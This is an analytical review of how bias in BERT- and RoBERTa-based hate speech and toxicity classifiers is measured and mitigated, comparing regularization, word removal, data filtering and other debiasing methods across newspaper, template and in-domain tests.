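*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* proposes a debiasing method that needs no word list, and also tests whether a list-based method, explanation regularization, helps with words missing from its list. The researchers trained BERT models to detect misogynistic tweets and tested them on template sentences about women. With the full list, explanation regularization raised the average subgroup AUC from 71.0 to 78.1. When they dropped "woman" and "women" from the list of penalized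 words, the AUC fell to 68.6, slightly below plain BERT. The regularized models varied a lot between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign that the benefit carried over to the missing words.

Kennedy and colleagues' own analysis is slightly more encouraging. They ranked words by their average importance in the Gab model before and after regularization. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, as intended, but "mosques" and "muhammad", which weren't on the list, also fell, by 260 and 635. Words such as "poisoned" and "infection" rose, which the team takes as evidence that the model had learned to use context. But "stayed" and "alive" also rose, and neither has an obvious connection to hate speech. Such rankings are also weak evidence of fairness. Wang and colleagues tested whether importance scores could identify the least biased of several models, and no score did so as reliably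 as measuring bias directly on held-out examples.

The list leaves out many groups. In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) built a different debiasing method around the same 25 words and found that its remaining mistakes included false positives on comments with "chinese" and "african" and missed abuse in comments with "irish" and "asian". None of these four terms is on the list, so a newspaper set selected with it has no articles chosen for them.

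The listed groups don't count equally. Five of the 25 words concern Islam ("muslim", "muslims", "islam", "islamic" and "allah") and one concerns Mexicans. If each word has about 500 articles, accuracy on articles about Islam affects the total about five times as much as accuracy on articles about Mexicans.

*ER-Test* (2022) suggests that penalties of this general kind can also make false positives less even across the listed terms. It trained models on Stormfront with five penalties based on a different importance score, and computed the false positive equality difference. Four penalties raised it on Stormfront, from 1.11 to between 1.39 and 2.18, and also raised it on tweets and Gab posts. The fifth, which imposed a looser requirement on the importance scores, lowered it on all three datasets. These penalties also encouraged the models to give weight to every word not on the list, which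 Kennedy and colleagues' penalty doesn't do, so the result may not apply to their models.

### Assumed labels and edited prose

Nobody annotated the newspaper articles. Kennedy and colleagues labeled them all non-hateful, which they call a heuristic assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a mainstream newspaper, but they don't report checking a sample of the articles, whereas Dixon and colleagues checked a sample of their Wikipedia passages. If 1% of the articles were hateful, a perfect classifier would score 99%. An error of that size would affect all the models about equally, so it would hardly change the comparison between them.

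A more serious complication is that newspapers quote racists to report on them, and a classifier may flag the article because of the quoted words. Classifiers still make this mistake. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the language model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it, although its explanations showed that it had recognized the quotation. Such an error is a false positive caused by the abusive quotation, not by the identity term.

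News also differs from forum posts in subject, vocabulary and style, and any of these differences could cause errors in a classifier trained only on Gab. The word-removal model gives a rough idea of how many. Its training and test text excluded the 25 words, yet it still flagged 10% of the articles, so those errors must come from something else in the text. Plain BERT flagged 22%, so perhaps a little over half of its false positives were due to the listed words. This division is rough because a model trained without the words may rely more on related ones such as "mosques".

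By the same reasoning, the listed words explain very little of the result for Stormfront.

| Model trained on Stormfront | In-domain F1 | Newspaper accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.44 ± 2.9 | 92.29 ± 4.1 |
| Word removal | 54.60 ± 1.7 | 92.47 ± 3.4 |
| Regularization, α = 0.1 | 55.55 ± 1.1 | 93.93 ± 3.6 |
| Regularization, α = 1.0 | 54.97 ± 1.1 | 95.40 ± 2.0 |

Deleting the ten words left newspaper accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that plain BERT flagged most of the articles for other reasons. Yet regularization, which targets the same ten words, raised accuracy by three points. Either it changed the model more broadly or part of the gain was due to chance. A matching set of newspaper articles without identity terms would help to separate these effects, because a classifier that is bad at newspaper prose in general would flag those articles too.

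Training choices also affect the level of the scores. Hateful posts were scarce, so the team weighted each one ten times as heavily as a harmless post when training on Gab, and eight times as heavily on Stormfront. This makes a model more likely to flag any text, including newspaper articles. BERT's 78% therefore depends partly on the weighting, though comparisons between models trained with the same weighting are still fair.

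Kennedy and colleagues argue that the test provides an external check, which held-out posts from Gab or Stormfront can't. In Dawson's announcement, Kennedy said that hate speech models often "break" on real-world data. Newspaper text can reveal these failures without annotators or artificial templates. The argument supports using the test to detect false positives, provided that a second score accompanies it, but it doesn't establish that every false positive comes from an identity term.

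### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments using the original team's code and data. They didn't run α = 1.0 on Gab, the setting that produced the 90% figure in the announcement.

| Training set and model | F1, original | F1, repeat | Newspaper accuracy, original | Newspaper accuracy, repeat |
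|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, BERT | 67.91 | 60.14 | 77.79 | 70.48 |
| Gab, word removal | 63.44 | 57.84 | 89.78 | 84.35 |
| Gab, no sampling, α = 0.1 | 64.14 | 56.45 | 89.43 | 90.23 |
| Gab, regularization, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 64.24 | 83.16 | 74.56 |
| Stormfront, BERT | 55.44 | 56.54 | 92.29 | 91.87 |
| Stormfront, word removal | 54.60 | 55.87 | 92.47 | 93.53 |
| Stormfront, no sampling, α = 0.1 | 53.82 | 55.24 | 95.39 | 92.56 |
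| Stormfront, regularization, α = 1.0 | 54.97 | 56.93 | 95.40 | 90.86 |

On Gab, the scores differed from those in the original experiment, but the pattern was the same. Regularization at α = 0.1 again beat plain BERT by about four points on both F1 and newspaper accuracy, and word removal again raised newspaper accuracy far more but lowered F1. Plain BERT scored seven points lower on the newspaper articles than it had originally. That difference is larger than the 5.4 points that regularization at α = 0.1 first gained over plain BERT, so newspaper accuracies from different teams can't be compared directly, even if the teams share their code.

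Regularization at α = 1.0 scored three points above plain BERT on the newspaper articles but one point below it on Stormfront. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

Purohit and colleagues' written conclusions don't always match these numbers. They state that they reproduced the Stormfront improvements on the newspaper set, which is inconsistent with their table. They also say they could not confirm that regularization has much higher recall than word removal on Gab, but they measured 66.2% for regularization and 56.0% for word removal, a slightly wider gap than in the original study. It is unclear how many times they trained the regularized models, since they describe ten runs in one place but say elsewhere that they lacked time for several runs.

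The newspaper set also isn't public. Kennedy and colleagues did not have the right to release the articles, and they advise others to build a similar set by searching news text for the same keywords. Purohit and colleagues got the data by writing to Kennedy's team. A new set will contain different articles, and that alone may change the scores.

Zhao and colleagues also reran the code on four data sets, but without the newspaper test. Regularization changed in-domain F1 by less than a point on Stormfront and two Twitter collections, and lowered it from 76.8 to 75.5 on Wikipedia comments. These results broadly support the claim that the method preserves in-domain performance, but the penalty had few opportunities to reduce it. The 25 terms appear in 21% of the Stormfront posts but only 6% of the Wikipedia comments and 4% of the larger Twitter collection.

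Wang and colleagues later found clearer benefits from the penalties on online comments about race, gender and religion. Across several importance scores, the penalties made false negative rates more even between groups, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers credit their choice of α, since an earlier study that tuned the penalty for accuracy alone got worse results. They measured bias on comments from the same collections as the training data, so their results don't show how the penalized models would perform on newspaper articles.

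## Three bias tests applied to the same classifiers

A classifier that does well on one bias test may do badly on another. Jin and colleagues scored the same hate speech classifiers on three tests, which makes it possible to see how often this happens. The tests measured differences in false positives on held-out posts, the equality difference on template sentences, and accuracy on newspaper sentences.

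Developers normally have to apply a debiasing method again for every new data set. Jin and colleagues ran the tests to find out whether the effect of debiasing a model once lasts through later fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. They trained RoBERTa on one data set with a debiasing method and discarded its final layer, which does the classifying. Then they attached a new final layer and trained the model on a second data set without debiasing.

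The effect partly persisted. Models trained only on Stormfront had a template difference of 11.51, while models first debiased on Gab had one of 6.86. But models first trained on Gab without debiasing reached 8.26, so about 70% of the improvement came from the extra training. Debiasing on Stormfront itself reduced the difference much further, to 3.80. However, Steed (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing a language model's bias before fine-tuning did little to change the classifier's behavior on two classification tasks, and that bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the disparities.

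### Where the results conflict

The tests are easiest to compare on models that Jin and colleagues trained in a single step. The first was plain RoBERTa. For the second, they set the embeddings of the 25 listed identity words to zero before training. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, so this model started with no information about what these words meant. The third used explanation regularization on the same 25 words, in the version without sampling, which takes less computation.

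For the in-domain test, they compared the false positive rate on posts containing the listed words with the rate on all posts. They don't make clear whether the result is one gap or a sum over the words. The template test uses the equality difference for false positives. The newspaper set again consists of harmless text containing the 25 words. The study's main text gives the set's size as 25,000 sentences, but the appendix gives it as 12,500.

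Lower differences and higher accuracies are better. The figures are averages over six training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training set and model | In-domain F1 | In-domain difference | Template difference | Newspaper accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, plain RoBERTa | 49.60 ± 1.0 | 46.43 ± 2.5 | 20.01 ± 5.7 | 72.08 ± 7.3 |
| Gab, zeroed embeddings | 43.76 ± 0.7 | 38.31 ± 2.0 | 11.95 ± 2.7 | 83.21 ± 5.2 |
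| Gab, regularization | 43.37 ± 1.8 | 29.29 ± 1.2 | 4.20 ± 1.6 | 81.22 ± 11 |
| Stormfront, plain RoBERTa | 53.74 ± 2.8 | 18.09 ± 2.7 | 11.51 ± 5.1 | 73.06 ± 10 |
| Stormfront, zeroed embeddings | 49.97 ± 0.6 | 18.80 ± 2.0 | 8.20 ± 0.3 | 70.15 ± 4.4 |
| Stormfront, regularization | 51.53 ± 1.1 | 13.43 ± 1.5 | 3.80 ± 0.4 | 83.73 ± 8.0 |

On Gab, zeroing the embeddings gave the best newspaper accuracy, two points above regularization, but its template difference was almost three times as large as regularization's. On Stormfront, zeroing improved the template difference from 11.51 to 8.20 but lowered newspaper accuracy from 73.06 to 70.15. A developer who ran only one of these tests on Stormfront would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether zeroing reduced bias depending on which test they chose.

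Some of this conflict is probably noise. On Gab, with six runs of each method, chance would commonly produce a gap of about five points in newspaper accuracy between zeroing and regularization, so a two-point lead means very little. Regularization is clearly better on the template test, where the gap of 7.75 in template difference is about six times what chance would commonly produce. On Stormfront, neither of the opposing changes from zeroing is large enough to be sure of.

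The results conflicted in a similar way when Jin and colleagues trained models on half of the Stormfront data. Regularization cut the template difference from 10.99 to 3.36, but newspaper accuracy stayed about the same, going from 66.28 to 65.23. They say the model "hardly generalizes" to newspaper text because the training set was small and Stormfront sentences differ in length from newspaper sentences. If they are right, the classifier was flagging many newspaper sentences for reasons unrelated to identity words, so a method aimed at those words couldn't help.

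Training on Stormfront before Gab, with no debiasing at either stage, improved the Gab model's template difference from 20.01 to 14.00 but reduced its newspaper accuracy from 72.08 to 66.71. The template difference improved for all ten alternatives to plain training that Jin and colleagues tried on the two full data sets in their main comparison. The in-domain difference and newspaper accuracy both worsened in two of these cases and both improved, sometimes only slightly, in the other eight.

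Debiasing can also do the opposite, lowering the in-domain difference while raising the template difference. *PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) tested methods that train a small set of parameters and then freeze them during fine-tuning. On Gab, sparse fine-tuning lowered the in-domain difference from 1.01 to 0.59 but raised the template difference from 0.01 to 0.25. LoRA lowered the first to 0.73 and raised the second to 0.12. The baseline template difference was already so close to zero that it could hardly improve.

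These numbers are also on a very different scale from those of Jin and colleagues, who reported an in-domain difference of 46.43 for an ordinary Gab model. The two teams probably used different units or formulas, since their different language models are unlikely to explain a 46-fold gap. The figures therefore can't be compared across the studies.

### Which words each test contains

The tests may not cover the same identity terms. Jin and colleagues don't list the terms in their template set, but it has 77,000 sentences, the same size as Dixon and colleagues' original. If it is the same set, only about nine of its 51 terms, including "gay", "muslim" and "black", are among the 25 words that the debiasing methods targeted. The newspaper set has no sentences chosen for the other terms, such as "queer", "deaf" and "canadian". However, Agarwal and colleagues describe a template set of the same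 size as covering 25 identifiers.

If zeroing removed all of a model's information about the 25 words, the model should treat them nearly alike, and the template difference between them should be close to zero. The remaining 11.95 on Gab could come from terms outside the list, or the model could have learned new embeddings for the listed words during training.

Jin and colleagues call the template difference their most reliable measure because the set is so large, and the in-domain difference less reliable because it rests on far fewer examples. They are right about the in-domain test. The listed words appear in about a fifth of Stormfront posts, and the test set has 1,752 harmless sentences, which leaves roughly 15 for each word. One more false positive would raise a word's rate by about seven points. The in-domain difference varied little between runs, but all the runs used the same posts,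 so an unrepresentative selection would affect each run in the same way and wouldn't show up in the standard deviation.

The size of the template set is less reassuring than it looks, given how much Seshadri and colleagues' rewordings changed the equality difference.

### The cost in F1

Regularization lowered F1 on Gab from 49.60 to 43.37, but in the 2020 study by Kennedy and colleagues it raised F1 slightly at its milder setting. Different versions of the penalty may explain the different results. Kennedy and colleagues also tested a version without sampling, which resembles the one Jin and colleagues used, and it lowered F1 by almost four points.

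The plain model's F1 is also much lower than the 67.91 that Kennedy and colleagues got for BERT, mostly because the test posts differ. About 9% of the posts in the later Gab test set were hateful, compared with 23% in the earlier one.

Jin and colleagues set each model's decision threshold at the equal-error-rate point, where the false positive and false negative rates match, so we can estimate both rates from F1. When 9% of posts are hateful, an F1 of 49.60 corresponds to an error rate of about 15% on both hateful and harmless posts. (A model with those rates would have an F1 of about 72 on the earlier test set.) The regularized model's F1 was six points lower, which corresponds to an error rate of about 19%. It therefore missed about four more of every 100 hateful posts and wrongly flagged about four more of every 100 harmless ones. On newspaper sentences, its false positive rate fell from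 28% to 19%.

### Variation between runs

Newspaper accuracy varied far more between runs than F1 did. When Jin and colleagues trained plain RoBERTa on half of the Gab data, newspaper accuracy averaged 68.55 over three runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the highest and lowest runs were at least about 35 points apart. The same models had an average F1 of 37.91 with a standard deviation of only 2.5. A developer checking them on held-out Gab posts would have found them similar, though one flagged far more newspaper sentences than another.

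Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They trained a system six times, changing only the random seed, which sets random choices such as the order of the training data. The share of words the system got wrong differed between runs by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another source. The run with the best in-domain result was the worst of the six on the other recordings. The in-domain data did not determine which of these solutions the system would learn.

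A larger test set doesn't remove this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the variation between training runs hardly changed. With 12,500 newspaper sentences and a false positive rate of 25%, the choice of sentences adds an uncertainty of only about 0.4 points, while retraining plain RoBERTa on Gab moved the score by 7.3, so adding sentences would help little. Jin and colleagues would have needed roughly 150 runs of each method to establish that a two-point difference between zeroing and regularization on Gab was real.

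Toxicity classifiers also vary this way in how evenly they treat groups. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, trained more than a dozen language models to detect toxic comments. They compared error rates on texts that mentioned religion, race or gender with those on texts that didn't, and found that changing the seed could alter these gaps more than it altered accuracy. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites an experiment on clinical text in which the gains from debiasing were no longer statistically significant once researchers accounted for randomness in training.

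Averages over several runs are the right way to compare methods. But a website uses one trained model, whose results may be far from the average, so the site's developer needs to run the bias test on that model.

### Stormfront in 2020 and 2021

Kennedy and colleagues reported a newspaper accuracy of 92.29 for plain BERT trained on Stormfront. For plain RoBERTa trained on the same Stormfront data, Jin and colleagues got 73.06, so the share of newspaper text wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 27%. Even with the large variation between runs, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 19 points. Several things had changed:

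- The language model was BERT in the earlier study and RoBERTa in the later one.
- The earlier test set had 5,000 articles selected with 10 identity terms. The later one had 12,500 or 25,000 sentences selected with 25 terms.
- Jin and colleagues used the equal-error-rate threshold, which Kennedy and colleagues don't mention.
- Kennedy and colleagues weighted hateful examples more heavily during training. Jin and colleagues don't mention doing so.

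The threshold could account for much of the fall. Kennedy and colleagues' precision and recall imply that their model wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless Stormfront sentences and missed 46% of the hateful ones. In the later study, an F1 of 53.74 at the equal-error-rate threshold implies that both rates were about 17%. The two models had almost the same F1, but the later one made about three times as many false positives on in-domain text and about three and a half times as many on newspaper text.

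RoBERTa or the different sentences could also have produced more false positives, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that the threshold was the cause. The two studies don't provide enough information to isolate the cause, which would require changing one thing at a time, for example by scoring the 2020 models on the 2021 sentences and then moving only the threshold.

Research on bias in large language models has the same difficulty. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, attribute its contradictory findings to benchmarks that differ in content, question format and measure all at once. They rewrote existing benchmarks in a common format so they could vary these features separately. Models that showed little preference when asked about one group at a time often showed a strong one when they had to choose between two groups. Without the common format, this effect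 of question form could have looked like a difference between models or data sets.

On Stormfront, the relative benefit of regularization differed less between the two studies than the accuracies did. Regularization removed about 40% of the newspaper false positives in both studies, if we take the stronger of Kennedy and colleagues' settings. This may be a coincidence, since the corresponding reductions on Gab were 55% and 33%.

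### The level and the spread of false positives

The tests would still conflict even if every study used the same model, words and threshold, because they measure different things. Accuracy on the newspaper test depends on the false-positive rate, which is how often a classifier flags harmless text containing identity terms, while the equality difference depends on how much that rate varies from term to term.

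Four invented classifiers illustrate the difference. Suppose a newspaper test set contains the same number of harmless sentences about each of ten groups. A second set contains harmless newspaper sentences without identity terms, and a third contains in-domain posts for measuring recall. For simplicity, the equality difference in the table uses the first set instead of templates.

| Classifier | Flagged without identity terms | Flagged with identity terms | Newspaper accuracy | Equality difference | In-domain recall |
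|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% for every group | 75% | 0 | 70% |
| B | 25% | 25% for every group | 75% | 0 | 70% |
| C | 1% | 8% for every group | 92% | 0 | 45% |
| D | 5% | 70% for one group, 20% for the other nine | 75% | 0.9 | 70% |

Classifier A has identity-term bias, since it flags a harmless sentence five times as often if the sentence mentions a group. Classifier B is bad at newspaper prose and flags a quarter of it whether or not it mentions a group. The two have the same newspaper accuracy. They also have the same equality difference, because each has the same error rate for all ten groups and every sentence in the test mentions a group. A template set like Dixon and colleagues' also can't show whether a classifier flags sentences more often when they mention a group, since all its sentences contain identity terms.

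An in-domain test could distinguish A from B because many ordinary posts contain no identity terms. Suppose one harmless post in five mentions a group and the false positive rates are the same as on newspaper text. A then flags 9% of harmless posts overall but 25% of those that mention a group, a gap of 16 points, while B has no gap. The comparison rate, or "background", therefore determines what a measure can detect, as Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) also emphasize in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*.

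Classifier C is A with a higher threshold. It gives every text the same score as A does, so the model is no less biased, but its newspaper accuracy is 17 points higher. It also misses 55% of hateful posts, compared with 30% for A. The bias appears to shrink if one looks at the gap in rates between sentences with and without identity terms, which falls from 20 points to 7, but appears to grow if one looks at the ratio, which rises from 5 to 8. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios can make a small difference look large when both rates are low, and they recommend publishing the original rates alongside the ratios.

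Classifier D's bias falls mostly on one group, which the equality difference shows and accuracy doesn't. One gap of 45 points and nine gaps of 5 points add up to 90 points, or 0.9. However, this sum depends on how many groups the test includes. With 20 groups, two flagged at 70% and the rest at 20%, it would be 1.8, even though the error rates and the share of groups affected would be the same. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of groups. This makes tests of different sizes comparable, but an average can still hide a large gap that affects only a few groups.

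Other bias measures also differ in whether they reflect level or spread. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) separates measures that rise with a model's general accuracy, such as subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, from those that respond only to differences between groups, such as the negative average equality gap. Models fine-tuned on clean labels had the best subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, but a model trained only on clean labels did best on the equality gap. The study suggests that the fine-tuned models may have had the best AUCs because they were more accurate in general, not because they were less biased.

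In Jin and colleagues' results, zeroing on Gab looks somewhat like D, and regularization looks more like A or B. The two methods flag similar shares of newspaper sentences, 17% and 19%, but false positives vary much more across the template terms with zeroing. The regularized model trained on half of Stormfront may be closer to B, since its false positives are fairly even across the template terms but frequent on newspaper text. These comparisons are tentative because the level of false positives is measured on newspaper sentences and the spread on templates.

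### Measurements that tell the classifiers apart

A researcher needs a matched control set to distinguish A from B. This set contains harmless texts from the same source as the bias test set, similar in length, date and subject but without identity terms. A's false positive rate is 20 points higher on the bias test set than on the control set, while B's is the same on both.

Matching the control set for length is important, given how Jin and colleagues explain their Stormfront result, and matching for subject may matter even more. Newspaper sentences with "muslim" may concern war or terrorism more often than randomly chosen sentences, and a classifier might flag them for words like "killed". In that case, a random control set would exaggerate the bias. A better control set would come from reports that cover similar events without naming a group. The match will never be perfect, so a small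 gap between the sets is weak evidence of bias.

Baldini and colleagues used a similar design when they compared comments that mention religion with comments that don't. They didn't match the two sets by subject or length, but they calculated the gaps separately for toxic and harmless comments, so a difference in the share of toxic comments can't be mistaken for bias.

With a control set, researchers can also measure bias without a threshold. They could compute the negative average equality gap, one of Borkan and colleagues' measures, from newspaper sentences with and without identity terms. This measure uses only the order of the scores, so A and C would get the same result.

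Assessing classifier D requires a false positive rate for each group. Researchers with a newspaper set can calculate these rates from the data they already have, because they selected each sentence using a known term. With 500 sentences per term and a rate of 25%, sampling uncertainty would be about two percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a group with a rate of 70%. Jin and colleagues published only the overall newspaper accuracy. The rates per term would have shown whether zeroing left some groups much worse off on real text, as the template results suggest.

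The false negative rate needs similar attention. In an experiment on sentiment classifiers, Czarnowska and colleagues found a marked difference in false negatives but none in false positives for sentences with terms for cisgender people. A newspaper test set can't reveal such a difference.

Recall on in-domain posts reveals the problem with classifier C. Jin and colleagues' threshold rule prevents the simplest form of this problem. If a debiasing method merely lowered all of a model's scores by the same amount, the equal-error-rate threshold would fall with them, and newspaper accuracy would stay the same. But the rule doesn't hold recall constant across models, since a model that is worse on in-domain posts makes more errors of both kinds. Researchers could instead set thresholds so that each model catches the same share of hateful posts, say 70%, and compare newspaper accuracy. Classifier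 C would then have the same threshold as A and would again score 75%.

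## Debiasing methods compared on toxic tweets

Experiments on toxic tweets show that comparing models at equal recall matters for in-domain bias tests too. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of debiasing methods that had worked on other language tasks. One trains the classifier alongside a second model that is given only the biased features. The other removes training examples that are too easy.

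Zhou and colleagues used 86,000 tweets from a collection that Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) describe in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. Five crowdworkers labeled each tweet. Most of the tweets were a random sample, but because abuse is rare, Founta's team picked an eighth of them for having a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. Zhou and colleagues discarded the spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets.

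They divided the words that might trigger a classifier into three categories.

| Category | What it contains | Test tweets with such words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless identity terms | Descriptive words for minority groups, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim" | 602 |
| Possibly offensive identity terms | Slurs, outdated terms and reclaimed words such as "queer" | 553 |
| Swear words | Profanity that doesn't refer to a group | 3,236 |

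The whole test set has 12,893 tweets and is in-domain.

### How the two families work

The first method, Learned-Mixin, begins with a simple classifier that sees only how often the listed words appear in a tweet. The main classifier, RoBERTa, reads the whole tweet. During training, the method combines their predictions:

combined probability of a label ∝ *p* × *b*^*g*

Here *p* is RoBERTa's probability for the label, *b* is the simple model's, and *g* is a learned number that sets how much the simple model counts for that tweet.

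Suppose the simple model gives a toxic tweet with a swear word a 95% chance of being toxic. If *g* is 1 and RoBERTa gives 50%, the combined prediction is already 95%, so training does little to teach RoBERTa about swear words. For a toxic tweet without swear words, the simple model might give 10%. RoBERTa would then have to give 90% just to bring the combined prediction up to 50%, so training pushes it to use other evidence. After training, the researchers discard the simple model and use RoBERTa alone.

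Zhou and colleagues trained one version against swear words and another against all three categories. They didn't train versions against either kind of identity term alone, because simple models given only those words were too inaccurate, at 63% and 67%. Labeling every tweet harmless would also be about 63% accurate on this collection.

The filtering methods need no word list. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards the tweets that most of them classify correctly, and repeats the process. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each tweet's correct label during training. Confidence stays high for easy tweets, stays low for hard ones, and varies for ambiguous ones. The team trained a separate classifier on each of these three subsets. Every filtered set had a third of the original tweets and the same proportion of toxic tweets, and a random third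 served as a control.

The table gives averages over three training runs, with the false positive rate for each word category in the last three columns.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Harmless identity terms | Possibly offensive identity terms | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 94.21 | 92.33 | 10.24 | 85.71 | 64.72 |
| Against swear-word bias | 89.65 | 85.59 | 13.99 | 85.71 | 43.74 |
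| Against all three categories | 90.44 | 86.94 | 11.15 | 71.43 | 44.55 |
| Random third | 94.07 | 92.18 | 9.33 | 83.33 | 67.15 |
| AFLite | 93.86 | 91.94 | 11.26 | 85.71 | 67.97 |
| Ambiguous tweets | 94.33 | 92.45 | 7.39 | 85.71 | 64.39 |
| Hard tweets | 94.50 | 92.61 | 6.26 | 85.71 | 61.95 |
| Easy tweets | 94.00 | 91.94 | 5.92 | 83.33 | 60.33 |

### Rates that rest on fourteen tweets

The false positive rates for possibly offensive identity terms take only three values, which suggests that they are based on very few harmless tweets, since a rate based on *n* tweets can only change in steps of 1/*n*. Two of the values, 71.43% and 85.71%, are 10/14 and 12/14. The third, 83.33%, is the average of two runs with 12 false positives and one with 11, and the published standard deviation of 3.4 points is consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues don't give the count, but about 14 of the 553 tweets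 are probably harmless.

With 14 tweets, an observed rate of 85.71% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 96%. Training against all three categories lowered the observed rate to 71.43%, a difference of only two tweets. F1 is no more informative, because if 539 of the 553 tweets are toxic, a classifier that flagged all 553 would have an F1 of 98.7, and plain RoBERTa's was 98.84.

The same reasoning gives about 293 harmless tweets with harmless identity terms and 205 with swear words. These counts are also inferred, but they match every rate in the table.

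The team also tried a second Twitter collection, in which 83% of the tweets were toxic. Training against all three categories raised the false positive rate on harmless identity terms from 25.00% to 28.57% and on swear words from 63.64% to 72.73%. It lowered the rate on possibly offensive identity terms from 57.14% to 42.86%. Each change could come from a single tweet, out of 28, 11 and 7 respectively.

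### What the false positive rates leave out

Training against swear-word bias cut false positives on swear words by 21 points, or about 43 tweets, but F1 on tweets with swear words fell from 97.34 to 87.87. Together with the inferred counts, this implies that the classifier missed about 586 of the 3,031 toxic tweets with swear words, compared with about 31 for plain RoBERTa. These misses account for most of the fall in overall accuracy from 94.21% to 89.65%. Adding the simple model back and using the combined prediction returned accuracy to about 94.2%, so the loss came from withholding information about swear words.

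The same training raised false positives on harmless identity terms from about 30 tweets to 41. A classifier that relies less on swear words may rely more on other words associated with toxicity, including identity terms. A difference of about 11 tweets is weak evidence, although the increase of 3.75 points exceeds the usual variation of 1.3 to 1.5 points between runs.

The presence of a harmless identity term correlated more strongly with toxicity in the easy tweets (0.077) than in the original training data (0.045), on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet the classifier trained on the easy tweets had the lowest false positive rate for such terms, 5.92%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a weaker association in the data doesn't necessarily produce a less biased model, and they call this classifier less competent because its F1 fell.

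The easy-trained classifier's false positive rate was low partly because it flagged fewer tweets about minorities, whether or not they were toxic. Its F1 on tweets with harmless identity terms was 86.81, compared with 89.76 for plain RoBERTa. By the same arithmetic as before, it made about 13 fewer false positives than plain RoBERTa on these tweets but missed about 26 more toxic ones, roughly 59 out of 309 in total. The classifier trained on hard tweets made only about one more false positive than the easy-trained one, missed about 15 fewer toxic tweets and had the highest overall accuracy. Ranking the two by false positive rate alone would therefore favour the worse classifier for most uses.

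### Hiding words from the classifier

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, ran a different method on the same test. Their system has a component that hides part of each tweet and passes the remaining words to two classifiers. The first sees only those words. The second also receives the category of listed words that the tweet contains. If that extra information helps the second classifier, then the meaning of the remaining words as evidence still depends on the category. The system penalizes the hiding component for the gap:

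loss = *L*₁ + penalty on the selection + λ × max(0, *L*₁ − *L*₂)

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the two classifiers' errors, λ weights the gap between them, and the middle term keeps the selected words few and close together. The aim is to select words that predict toxicity equally well in every category.

The method reduced false positives on harmless identity terms from 8.4% to 3.4%, while overall F1 fell from 91.7 to 91.0. Part of the improvement may come from selecting the saved version with the fewest false positives on validation data among those with acceptable F1. F1 on tweets with identity terms also fell, from 90.1 to 85.5, which implies that the share of toxic tweets missed there rose from about 11% to 23%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that chance in a small sample and labeling problems may explain this fall. But F1 fell similarly with other methods, so it is at least as plausible that the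 classifiers became less likely to flag tweets with identity terms in general.

As a baseline, Chuang and colleagues deleted every listed word before training and testing. This more than doubled the false positive rate on harmless identity terms, to 18.3%. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, deleting 25 identity terms roughly halved the false positives on newspaper articles. The two experiments tested different kinds of text, and Chuang and colleagues also deleted swear words. They suspect that unlisted words carried the bias.

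### Toxic sentences without swear words

Zhou and colleagues also tested on 3,000 sentences from outside Twitter, 300 of them toxic. The toxic sentences came from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, for which Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the messages that had fooled the classifier, and in the next round workers had to fool both the original and the latest version. The harmless sentences came from friendly conversations between strangers, and two other workers had checked each one.

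Only 1% to 3% of the toxic messages written to fool a classifier contained obscenities, compared with 18% of those that workers wrote without trying to fool one. One toxic message without obscenities is "Cheese is made by french people who smell".

The set mostly removes the association between swearing and toxicity, rather than reversing it as Zhou and colleagues describe, because friendly small talk is unlikely to contain many swear words either. It therefore tests whether a classifier can find toxicity without obvious words, but it is a poor test of false alarms on harmless swearing or mentions of a group.

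Both versions of Learned-Mixin had a higher F1 than plain RoBERTa on these sentences, but the filtering methods did not. Learned-Mixin had trained on three times as many tweets as the filtered models, which may explain part of the difference. None of the classifiers did well. Training against swear-word bias thus helped on toxic sentences without swear words but did badly on toxic tweets with them.

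### Accuracy when a tenth of the test is toxic

Zhou and colleagues reported F1 rather than accuracy on these sentences, 90% of which an always-harmless classifier would get right.

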